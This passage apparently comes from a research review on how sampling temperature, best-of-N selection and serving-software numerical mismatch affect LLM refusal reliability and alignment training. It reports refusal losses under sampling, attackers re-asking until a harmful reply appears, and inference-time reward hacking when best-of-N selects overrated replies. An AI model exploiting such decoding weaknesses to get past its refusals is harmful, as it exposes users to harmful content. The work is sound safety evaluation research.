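The next table gives percentages. The two middle columns cover all 1,300 harmful prompts, and the last column covers every prompt, harmful or not, that the model refused under greedy decoding.

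| Model | Harmful prompts refused, greedy | Harmful prompts refused, T = 2.0 | Greedily refused prompts with a non-refusal in ten samples: T = 1.0 / 1.5 / 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.4 | 75.7 | 17.2 / 21.7 / 25.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.3 | 85.0 | 10.9 / 14.9 / 20.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.6 | 80.0 | 14.2 / 18.6 / 28.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 83.5 | 82.3 | 10.5 / 15.8 / 20.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.7 | 80.8 | 16.9 / 25.8 / 38.2 |
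| Gemma-4-12B | 79.2 | 78.3 | 6.8 / 10.1 / 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 76.0 | 3.2 / 5.9 / 15.6 |

The difference between the middle columns is the transfer gap for a developer who tests greedy replies and then releases a product that samples at T = 2.0. It ranges from about +1 point for Gemma-4-E2B and Gemma-4-12B to about +9 points for Qwen3.8.

The survival figures make sampling look worse than this because they cover only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so they count refusals that sampling loses but not ones it gains. Also, about 11% of the greedy refusals were to prompts the model should have answered, so losing those is an improvement.

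The two largest gaps seem to have different causes. At T = 2.0, Gemma-4-E4B refused fewer harmful prompts and answered slightly more harmless ones, so it became more compliant in general. Qwen3.8 refused fewer harmful prompts but also answered fewer harmless ones. About 7% of its replies to one dataset were garbled, which could explain much of its gap.

These results depend on truncation as well as temperature. Six of the models used their default or recommended settings, which keep at most 20 or 64 tokens at each step. Llama's default is top-p alone, and in a trial of that setting the detector flagged 70.5% of its replies as garbled at T = 1.5 and nearly all of them at T = 2.0. This fits the arithmetic above, in which top-p barely limits a large number of low-probability tokens. Howard and colleagues therefore ran Llama with p-less sampling, which adapts its cutoff to the probabilities at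 each step. A product with looser truncation could lose more refusals at the same temperature.

Samples that departed from the stock opening were usually still refusals. Of Qwen2.5's 91 greedy refusals to harmful prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2.0, 43% of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, yet about 93% of samples on those 91 prompts were still refusals. Across all three datasets, stock refusals fell from 72.5% of samples on greedily refused harmful prompts at T = 1.0 to 47.3% at T = 2.0, but differently worded refusals replaced most of them. Coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Chance departures from the opening thus weakened refusal much less than the harmful openings that other researchers inserted, probably because many of the likely alternatives to a stock refusal are also refusals.

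The failures were also concentrated on a minority of prompts. For Qwen2.5, 25% of prompts had at least one non-refusal in ten samples, compared with the roughly 47% expected if every prompt had the same 6.2% risk. When the greedy reply was a harmless non-refusal, only 0.7–1.4% of samples at T = 2.0 were harmful.

The replies had at most 128 tokens, and Howard and colleagues turned reasoning off in five of the models, so they would have missed switches between refusing and complying late in a long reply. Three of the researchers labelled 50 replies by hand. Their majority verdict matched the judges' on 45, and the judges labelled the other five as refusals when the majority did not. The true refusal rates may therefore be somewhat lower than reported, under both greedy decoding and sampling.

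### Checking for a greedy refusal first

Howard and colleagues propose a remedy, refusal-gated decoding, that changes the decoder but not the weights. The model starts its reply greedily, and after each token the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. If the text no longer fits any of them, the software discards it and samples a new reply from the original prompt. If the text still fits when the greedy reply ends, the user receives that reply. Prompts whose greedy text is discarded get exactly the same distribution of replies as under ordinary sampling.

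Each model's list of refusals includes standard phrases and a few openings learned from its own refusals. The check is quick because most answers differ from every refusal on the list within a few tokens, and the software can reuse its computation on the prompt.

At T = 2.0, the method raised the share of greedy refusals that survived sampling from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model. For requests that the model would answer, the median delay rose by 2.2–4.3%. Generating a complete greedy reply first would have nearly doubled the delay.

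A variant adds a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state at the end of the prompt to predict whether greedy decoding will produce a refusal. The classifier is almost perfectly accurate, and the software skips the check when the prediction is confident, which cuts the added delay to at most 0.5%.

The method preserves mistaken refusals along with correct ones. With it, models answered harmless prompts 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points less often than under ordinary sampling. It also doesn't help when the model answers a harmful prompt under greedy decoding. Most of the remaining losses came from refusals with wording the list did not cover. The list missed 20% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals at T = 2.0, and about a fifth of those became non-refusals when the model sampled.

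Other remedies had larger side effects. Classifiers that screened prompts for harm protected a similar share of refusals, but they also triggered greedy decoding for up to 77% of the JailbreakBench prompts that a model would have answered, which removes the variety that sampling is meant to provide. Howard and colleagues also tried SafeDecoding on Llama, using a second, safety-tuned model to steer the first two tokens. Llama refused more harmful prompts with SafeDecoding than with refusal-gated decoding, but it answered only 34% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, compared with 86% under refusal-gated decoding.

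### Giving the same prompt twenty times

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters at four temperatures from 0 to 1, with truncation switched off. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts with five random seeds at each temperature. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

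Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of replies to a prompt that have the most common label:

$$\text{SSI}(x)=\frac{\max_c n_c(x)}{N}$$

where $n_c(x)$ is the number of replies to prompt $x$ with label $c$, and $N$ is the total number of replies. With 15 refusals, three partial answers and two full answers, the index is 15/20 = 0.75. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, which applied to 6.7–12.0% of prompts, depending on the model.

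The index measures consistency regardless of which label is most common, so a model that complied every time would score a perfect 1. Gemma 3 12B had the highest average index, 0.965, and also the lowest refusal rate, 78.5%.

Larsen also reports a flip rate, the percentage of prompts whose replies did not all have the same label. These are the rates over five seeds at each temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
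|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| T = 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Across all 20 settings, between 18% and 28% of prompts flipped. Many flips involved partial compliance. Merging partial compliance with refusal lowers the four-model average flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%, while merging it with full compliance lowers the rate to 17.8%. The 11.4% figure includes only prompts that switched between full compliance and something safer, so it better indicates how often a flip would be serious.

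Stability varied widely with the subject of the request. Larsen classed 89% of copyright requests as unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. The set contained 112 copyright requests, so they could account for most of the unstable prompts. Responses seem to be least stable when it is unclear whether the model should refuse.

Verdicts can flip between runs even at T = 0, because serving software can change the probabilities slightly. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0–4.3% of verdicts flipped between repeated greedy runs, though the flips nearly cancelled in the average.

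The judge caused some of Larsen's flips too, since it ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and could label the same text differently each time. Among prompts for which all five greedy replies were identical, Larsen found that the judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. If it was equally inconsistent on Qwen 2.5's other prompts, it would account for about 50 of that model's 81 flips at T = 0. When Larsen kept only the Llama and Qwen 2.5 replies that a second judge labelled the same way, the flip rate over all settings fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the judge's inconsistency doesn't easily explain why flips became more common as the temperature rose.

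Larsen recommends more samples per prompt at higher temperatures. For Llama, one greedy reply matched the majority label of all five greedy replies 98.7% of the time, so one is enough at T = 0. At T = 0.3, three replies matched 97.4% of the time. At T = 1.0, one reply matched 90.3% of the time and three matched 94.8%, so Larsen recommends more than three at T = 0.7 and above. A tester who pools several temperatures should draw ten replies.

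Larsen had only five replies per temperature to compare against. Using all five guarantees a match, so these figures can't show that five are enough. The majority label is also a lenient standard for safety, because a prompt with three refusals and two harmful answers counts as refused. Later estimates of rare failures need a different calculation.

### Steady averages and unsteady prompts

More flips do not necessarily mean more harmful answers. In Larsen's data, flips were most common on average at T = 1.0, but full compliance was least common there, at 3.0% of replies, compared with about 7% at the three lower temperatures, as calculated from the overall totals. Larsen suggests that replies at T = 1.0 may have been too incoherent to be useful, but the data can't confirm this because none of the three labels covers garbled text. Howard and colleagues checked for garbled text at T = 1.0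 and found it in at most 0.1% of Qwen2.5's replies to harmful prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding, although their decoder used truncation.

Another possible reason is that sampling can add refusals as well as remove them. Suppose the first token decides whether a model refuses a harmful prompt or gives a harmful answer, and the probability of refusal is 0.3. The model never refuses this prompt under greedy decoding, but under sampling it refuses 30% of the time at T = 1 and about 40% at T = 2.

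Gains and losses can cancel exactly. Imagine 100 harmful prompts. For 80 of them, the chance of a refusal is 0.95, and for the other 20 it is 0.2. With greedy decoding, the model refuses the first 80 every time, for a refusal rate of 80%. With sampling at T = 1, the rate is

$$0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.2=0.80$$

which is the same. But with five samples per prompt, about 23% of the first group and 67% of the second would get a mixture of refusals and answers, so the flip rate would rise from zero to about 32%. A benchmark that reports only averages would show no change at all.

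In tests by Howard and colleagues, Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by less than one percentage point between greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 2.0. Yet 14.5% of the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding got at least one non-refusal in ten samples.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, also found little change in the average compliance rate. They gave six models 440 unsafe instructions, once at T = 0.7 and once with greedy decoding, and each model's compliance rate differed by at most five percentage points. Under sampling, the four models that mostly refused complied slightly less often, and the two that mostly complied did so slightly more often. These differences may be noise, since Vicuna's rate is 32% at T = 0.7 in this comparison and 35% elsewhere in the paper. Average compliance also varied little over three sampled runs of 26 models.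 These averages don't show how many individual prompts flipped between refusal and compliance.

According to Xie and colleagues, benchmark designers don't agree on a temperature. TrustLLM uses 1 for generation tasks, to get more varied replies, while version 0.5 of the MLCommons AI Safety Benchmark uses 0.01, to reduce variation. The MLCommons designers list the low temperature as a limitation, because models may give more unsafe replies at higher temperatures.

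Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, found a small rise in the average failure rate as temperature increased. One small model, Gemma 3N E4B, gave 100 replies to each prompt at each temperature. About 5.5% of replies were failures at T = 0, 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1.0. Some of that rise could be garbled text, since Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure along with harmful replies in a companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026). Broadwater also notes there that a single reply per prompt can't show whether a model always refuses or sometimes complies.

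Temperature seems to have a stronger effect on some reasoning models. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. They measured the share of individual replies that were safe and the share of prompts for which all five replies were safe. Both models became less safe as the temperature rose. For the smaller model, the share of prompts with five safe replies fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature increased to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k had little effect.

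A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before it answers, which gives sampling more chances to change the outcome. This could explain the larger effect, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test it. Both models also gave many unsafe replies under greedy decoding, so more prompts were probably borderline for them than would be for a well-aligned model.

In the same study, Jiang and colleagues compared greedy decoding with each model's default sampling for 12 reasoning models on two datasets. Sampling gave a higher share of safe replies in 16 of the 24 comparisons. The greedy tests used 310 and 250 prompts but the sampled tests used only 60 and 50, so small differences are weak evidence. The two safety measures also gave very different results under the same decoder. For a 14-billion-parameter model on one dataset, 58% of sampled replies were safe, but all five replies were safe for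 only 27% of prompts.

### Which temperature did training use?

The supervised loss and the standard RLHF objective both use the model's unmodified probabilities, which correspond to sampling at T = 1. Greedy decoding therefore differs from what training optimizes, though these studies mostly treat it as the normal case and higher temperatures as the departure. A developer can also sample training replies at another temperature, and the transfer gap for refusals would then depend on both the training and decoding temperatures.

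Howard et al. and Larsen tested already trained models and varied only the temperature used to generate replies. Their results allow a comparison of decoders but can't show whether refusals are most reliable at the temperature used in training.

The mathematics experiments by Butt and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the form of sampling used in training affects how much a model's behavior differs between greedy decoding and sampling. Before training, Llama 3B's sampled score on MATH-500 was 12.8 points below its greedy score. The gap was 1.2 points after training on tokens sampled at T = 1, and 5.4 points after soft training. The same may not hold for refusals or at other temperatures.

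The temperature formula suggests that training on replies sampled at a higher temperature could make refusals more reliable. If there is only one alternative to refusing, a model that refuses 99% of the time at T = 1 refuses only 91% of the time at T = 2. To refuse 99% of the time at T = 2, it would need to refuse 99.99% of the time at T = 1. Rewarding replies sampled at T = 2 would therefore keep raising the probability of refusal after training at T = 1 had almost no failures left to correct, unless the KL penalty prevented it. Training at high temperatures would also produce more garbled replies, which might teach the model coherence more than refusal.

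A direct test would be to train several copies of one model, changing only the temperature of the training samples, and then measure how often each copy refuses at a range of temperatures. This would require counting garbled text separately and drawing many replies per prompt, because refusals could rise on some prompts and fall on others without changing the average.

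## Training for one reply, deploying the best of several

Temperature acts on each token, but some products also choose between whole replies. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Standard alignment training rewards single replies, so it can favour a model that does worse once a product adds this selection step. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed how to train for a known selection procedure, which improved win rates by up to 3–8%, depending on the task.

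### How selection can reverse a ranking

Suppose each reply's score is its percentile among the reference model's replies to the same prompt, so a reply that scores 0.70 beats 70% of them. Policy A's replies always score 0.70, while Policy B's score 0.40 or 0.95 with equal probability. The win rates below compare each policy with the reference model when both use the same procedure.

| | One reply | Best of four | Worst of four |
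|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentile, A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average percentile, B | 0.675 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Win rate, A | 70% | 24% | 99% |
| Win rate, B | 67.5% | 77% | 88% |

A is slightly better than B on a single reply. With best-of-four selection, B's reply is at 0.95 unless all four attempts come out at 0.40, which happens one time in 16. A gains nothing from selection because its replies are all at 0.70. It now loses to the reference model, since it wins only when all four reference replies are below 0.70. When an attacker keeps asking until the model gives a harmful answer, the worst of four matters, and B's worst reply is far worse than A's.

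B's transfer gap is −0.24 for the best of four and +0.24 for the worst of four, while A's is zero for both. In a best-of-four product, B would do 0.22 better than A. A's zero gap doesn't show this because a transfer gap compares one set of weights with itself, not with other weights.

Both policies are extreme, and a KL penalty would normally prevent training from reaching them. But Butt and colleagues saw a milder version of the pattern in their mathematics experiments, where training on ordinary reasoning tokens made Llama 3B much better on a single attempt but slightly worse over 32 attempts.

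### Selection as a change to the policy

The best of N replies is at or below percentile $u$ only if all N are, which has probability $u^N$. The derivative, $Nu^{N-1}$, shows how much more or less often a reply appears after selection. If $C_\pi(x,y)$ is the percentile of reply $y$ among the policy's own replies, the emitted text follows

$$\text{BoN}_\pi(y\mid x)=N\,\pi(y\mid x)\,C_\pi(x,y)^{N-1}$$

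$$\text{WoN}_\pi(y\mid x)=N\,\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(1-C_\pi(x,y)\big)^{N-1}$$

where WoN is worst-of-N. With four replies, best-of-N makes a reply at the 95th percentile 3.4 times as likely and halves the probability of a median one. The formulas assume that no two replies have the same score. This is a reasonable approximation for long, varied replies but not for a plain refused-or-complied label.

### Why a transformed reward is enough

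Let $\mathcal T$ stand for any such procedure, and let $W^{\mathcal T}$ be the policy's win rate over the reference model when both use it. Balashankar and colleagues set the objective

$$\max_\pi\;W^{\mathcal T}(\pi\succ\pi_{\text{ref}}\mid x)-\beta\,\mathbb D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The penalty applies to the model before selection because the same model may have other uses. For every procedure, there is provably a transformed reward $\mathcal R$ for which ordinary RLHF has the same optimum.

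Part of this is almost immediate. The exact solution of the RLHF objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\mathcal R/\beta)$, so setting $\mathcal R=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ makes any desired policy $\pi^*$ the optimum. But this requires knowing $\pi^*$ already. To learn more about the reward, set the derivative of the objective with respect to the probability of one reply to zero, with a multiplier $\alpha$ to keep the probabilities summing to one:

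$$\frac{\partial W^{\mathcal T}}{\partial\pi(y\mid x)}-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\Big)+\alpha=0$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the RLHF solution again, with the first term as its reward. The reward for a reply should therefore be how much the win rate after selection would rise if the model wrote that reply slightly more often. The solution is still circular because this reward depends on the optimal policy, and computing the reward exactly would involve every possible reply.

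### Percentiles as rewards

Balashankar and colleagues avoid the circularity for best-of-N and worst-of-N by first calibrating the reward. The calibrated reward, which is the percentile used in the example, is the chance that a reply outscores a random reply from the reference model, with ties counting half. Raw scores are not comparable across prompts, because the relation between score and rank differed when the researchers scored 100 replies to each of ten prompts.

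After calibration, the reference model's replies are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, whatever the model. The right transformation then depends only on the selection procedure and $\beta$, so developers can find it by simulation without training a language model. Let $F(u)$ be the share of the trained model's replies at or below percentile $u$. The slopes of the ideal transformations are

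$$\Phi_{\text{BoN}}'(u)=N^2F(u)^{N-1}u^{N-1}$$

$$\Phi_{\text{WoN}}'(u)=N^2\big(1-F(u)\big)^{N-1}(1-u)^{N-1}$$

For N = 1, both slopes are 1, so the reward is the percentile. For N = 4 and a model that still matches the reference, the best-of-N slope is 0.25 at the median and 11.8 at the 95th percentile, while the worst-of-N slope is 11.8 at the 5th percentile. Training for best-of-N therefore rewards improving excellent replies, and training for worst-of-N rewards improving terrible ones.

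In simulations, simple exponentials did almost as well as the ideal curves. For four replies, these are $e^{10u}$ for best-of-N and $-e^{-10u}$ for worst-of-N. Half of the first curve's total rise occurs above the 93rd percentile, and half of the second's occurs below the 7th. In the example, $e^{10u}$ gives A an average reward of about 1,100 and B about 6,700, while $-e^{-10u}$ gives A −0.0009 and B −0.009. Ordinary training on single replies would now favor the right policy for each procedure, B for best-of-N and A for worst-of-N.

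The researchers estimated each percentile from 100 reference replies per prompt. Replies that beat all 100 score exactly 1, even if some are better than others. This could matter for large N, where selection is mostly between replies near the top.

### The size of the gains

The tests used PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, for both the policy and the reward model, and PPO for training. A larger model, PaLM-2 M, judged the results. The tasks were helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue, from datasets published by Anthropic, and summarizing Reddit posts. With N = 4, the gains over the best competing method were:

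| Task | Procedure | Largest gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Best of four | 3% |
| Summarization | Best of four | 8% |
| Harmlessness | Worst of four | 5% |

For best-of-N, the gains were larger with 32 replies than with four.

Part of the gain comes from calibration. Even without selection, training on calibrated rewards beat the competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness and matched them on summarization. GRPO, which also adjusts rewards for each prompt, had a similar win rate to Balashankar and colleagues' method on single replies but did worse on the best of four, so the transformation seems to contribute to the gain as well.

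*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow et al., 2025) reports a gain of similar size in mathematics, raising the best-of-N accuracy of Gemma 2B from 26.8% to 30.8% on a set of competition problems. The models learned to mix their best responses with more varied ones, much like policy B.

These figures suggest that ignoring selection usually lowers performance by a few percentage points, far less than the example implies. There is less evidence on safety, because only the harmlessness task addresses it. Its measure was a win rate, so the 5% gain doesn't show how often the worst of four replies was harmful. The judge also agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time, although human raters often agree with each other no more than that.

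### When the deployed procedure is unknown

A developer may not know how many replies (N) a product will generate, or may sell access to a model that customers use in different ways. Guessing N wrong seems fairly harmless. Balashankar and colleagues found that $e^{5u}$ worked better for two replies and $e^{10u}$ for four, but both beat the competing methods at N = 2, 4 and 32.

Training for the best of several replies but deploying only one is riskier. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model to solve each problem at least once in eight attempts. Over five runs, pass@8 on MATH-500 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, but pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%, so the original model would have been better for a product that showed users a single answer.

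This drop can't come from a conflict like the one between A and B, because each answer is simply right or wrong. For any one problem, a higher chance $p$ of a correct answer improves both measures. The conflict arises between problems, which share the same weights. The training signal for pass@k multiplies each problem's ordinary gradient by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For k = 8, this factor is 3.8 when $p=0.1$ and less than one millionth when $p=0.9$. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, and changes that help with those problems can worsen its answers to others. Barakat and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients during training. It was slightly acute at the start and obtuse at every later checkpoint, where a small step to improve pass@8 tended to lower pass@1.

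The same arithmetic suggests a problem for refusals. If a model refuses a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that all N replies are refusals is $p^N$, which has slope $Np^{N-1}$ in $p$. Training directly to maximize $p^N$ would push hardest on prompts the model already refuses nearly every time and would almost ignore those it usually answers. Barakat and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, so it is not yet known whether this happens in safety training.

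One model can also be trained for several procedures at once. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, point out that Balashankar and colleagues' practical method is limited to a single reward, to win rates, and to procedures similar to best-of-N. Their method recomputes the derivative of the objective at every training step, using the current policy and a few sampled replies, and uses the result as the reward in GRPO, so it doesn't need the optimal policy in advance. They proved that an idealized version converges to the optimum for best-of-N, but the proof doesn't cover worst-of-N.

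Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for two products, one that picks the most helpful of four replies and one that picks the most harmless. With this selection, the model achieved better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than one trained on the weighted average of the two rewards, but without it the model did no better. The method keeps replies varied so that there is more to select from, which doesn't help when the model generates only one reply.

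Developers who can't retrain a model can adapt its prompt. In *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) tested this on six tasks and found it important to account for the inference procedure when choosing the prompt.

### When the selecting reward model is flawed

So far, the reward model has been right about which reply is best. Suppose instead that it gives the top score to 1% of replies that are in fact worthless, and scores the rest correctly and evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-N emits a worthless reply whenever one appears among the candidates:

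| Number of replies | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the reward model | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Average true quality | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Beyond about ten replies, the score keeps rising while quality falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where this begins the hacking threshold. Real thresholds can be similarly low. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that results got worse beyond 16 replies when 25% of the preference labels were wrong, which is about the level of disagreement in real data.

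Training for best-of-N could make this worse, because its transformation puts most of the reward at the top of the scale, where the overrated replies are. Exact calibration can't change their rank, because it preserves the order of replies to the same prompt. Balashankar and colleagues tested reward models by adding a stock phrase to the preferred replies in the training data and to the rejected replies in the test data. They report that the calibrated models kept more of their accuracy, but since exact calibration can't change the ranking, the improvement probably comes from how they trained those models.

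A gentler selection rule limits the damage. Soft best-of-N, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, draws one of the N candidates at random with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(\lambda r_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^N\exp(\lambda r_j)}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of candidate $i$. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N, λ = 0 gives a single random reply, and a very negative λ gives worst-of-N. As N grows with λ fixed, the emitted text approaches the exact RLHF solution with β = 1/λ. In the example, λ = 10 keeps average quality at about 0.82 however large N becomes, while ordinary best-of-N falls toward zero. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found in theory and in experiments that this smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor.

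Other recent work controls the selection without softening it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking when success is measured by win rate. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses logged replies to estimate how well each value of N would perform. Its cautious rule guards against choosing a harmful N by picking the one with the highest lower confidence bound on improvement over the reference model.

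## Serving software that changes the probabilities

The software that runs a model can change its output without anyone intending it, unlike a selection rule such as best-of-N, which developers choose deliberately. Studies from 2026 show that reinforcement learning can fail solely because of the mismatch described earlier between the generator (often a fast engine such as vLLM) and the trainer. Tests on finished models show how serving software affects refusals.

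### Where the difference comes from

Computers round after each operation, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. A network computes every logit from many such sums, and the two programs often add in different orders.

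Even a single program can compute different probabilities for the same prompt, depending on how many other prompts it processes in the same batch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) explains that a graphics processor may divide up the same sum differently when the batch size changes.

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive because they send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which experts a layer selects. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared such a model with an ordinary one. The two programs produced similar logits for the ordinary model, but a small share of the logits differed widely for the mixture-of-experts model. Large differences were more common when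 the programs selected different experts at more layers.

Some systems widen the gap to save time, by running the generator at lower precision than the trainer or letting it keep using old weights while the trainer updates its own. Record-keeping can also add errors, as Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. For example, if the trainer converts a reply's text back into tokens, it may get a different sequence from the one the generator sampled.

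### From one token to a whole reply

Let $q_t$ be the probability that the generator gave to the token it sampled at position $t$, and $p_t$ the probability that the trainer computes for that token with the same weights. The mismatch ratio is $k_t=p_t/q_t$. For a whole reply, the ratios multiply:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}k_t=\exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\Big),\qquad \delta_t=\log p_t-\log q_t$$

If the trainer gave every token 0.98 times the probability the generator gave it, the trainer would assign a 500-token reply a probability about 24,000 times lower. Real errors have both signs but cancel only partly, because the generator more often picks tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the trainer does. With a generator that used 8-bit numbers, Li and colleagues measured a difference of about 0.02 in log-probability per token. Over long replies, the difference added up to 8.9, a factor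 of about 7,300 in probability.

The average also hides a few large differences. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference was small in every batch, but the largest differences in log-probability were near 1, which is a factor of 2.7 in probability. In a greedy reply from Qwen3-8B, the generator continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most probable token was a colon followed by line breaks.

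Yu and colleagues separated the disagreement between the programs from the model's confidence in the token:

$$k_t=p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the token's log-odds in the trainer minus its log-odds in the generator. Its typical size hardly depended on confidence, but a given $\varepsilon_t$ moves the ratio further from 1 when confidence is lower. If $\varepsilon_t=1$, the ratio is 1.86 for a token with $p_t=0.5$ and 1.02 for one with $p_t=0.99$.

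A small change in the ratio can still matter for refusals. If the trainer gives a refusal token a probability of 0.99 and $\varepsilon_t=1$, the generator gives it 0.973, so the chance of some other opening rises from 1% to 2.7%. A difference this large is unusual, but an average over all tokens would not show it.

### Why training goes wrong

In this case, training scores real text that the generator sampled in the ordinary way, and the reward is correct for that text. The error is in the probabilities that the trainer uses to compute the update, so it harms learning first. As with the straight-through estimator, training can go wrong even when the scores in training and in use match.

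REINFORCE relies on the gradient of the log-probability averaging to zero over the model's own samples. Over samples from a slightly different distribution $q$, it averages to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[q\,\|\,p_\theta\big]$$

which is generally not zero. The weights would then move even if every possible next token were equally good. After a promising start to a reply, this extra push makes the trainer imitate the generator's probabilities. After a mistake, it pushes the trainer away from them.

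To measure the damage, the zero-mismatch study built VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with REINFORCE, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. The vLLM run improved at first but got worse after step 280, and its validation score on AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534.

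GRPO, which makes several updates from each batch of replies, also failed with vLLM. It compares each token's current probability with an old one, which the trainer can recompute or take from the generator's records. In runs with Qwen3-1.7B, the training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and was near zero after step 1,665. With vLLM and the generator's records, it fell to about 0.4. Training with VeXact remained stable with all three random seeds.

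In the run that collapsed completely, the reward was already falling while the usual warning sign, the estimated KL divergence between the current and old policies, was still close to its value in the VeXact run.

Using the generator's records doesn't solve the problem, because the trainer still computes each update from its own probabilities. In the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the direction the reward implied, compared with none under VeXact. The study's explanation is that some updates improve the trainer's numbers without improving what the generator writes. This is the closest these experiments come to a transfer gap.

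### Numerical error and stale weights

When the generator's weights are also out of date, the difference has two parts. Li and colleagues separated them exactly by having the trainer compute a third probability with the generator's old weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$:

$$\delta_t=\underbrace{\log p_\theta-\log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}-\log q}_{\text{numerical error}}$$

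The 8-bit generator's numerical error stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training, while policy lag grew a hundredfold because every update moved the trainer further from the old weights.

The best correction depends on the cause of the mismatch. Importance weighting multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the generator's, here capped at 2. Score centering subtracts the generator's average gradient at each position, which removes the unwanted push. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle after 40 training steps. The untrained model scored 8.2%, and training without a mismatch raised this to 46.5%.

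| Correction | 8-bit generator | Stale generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Importance weighting | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Numerical error biases every update by about the same amount, so score centering can remove most of the harm. With policy lag, a biased update increases the lag, which biases the next update further. The stale generator in this test was also an extreme case, since it kept its initial weights for all 40 steps.

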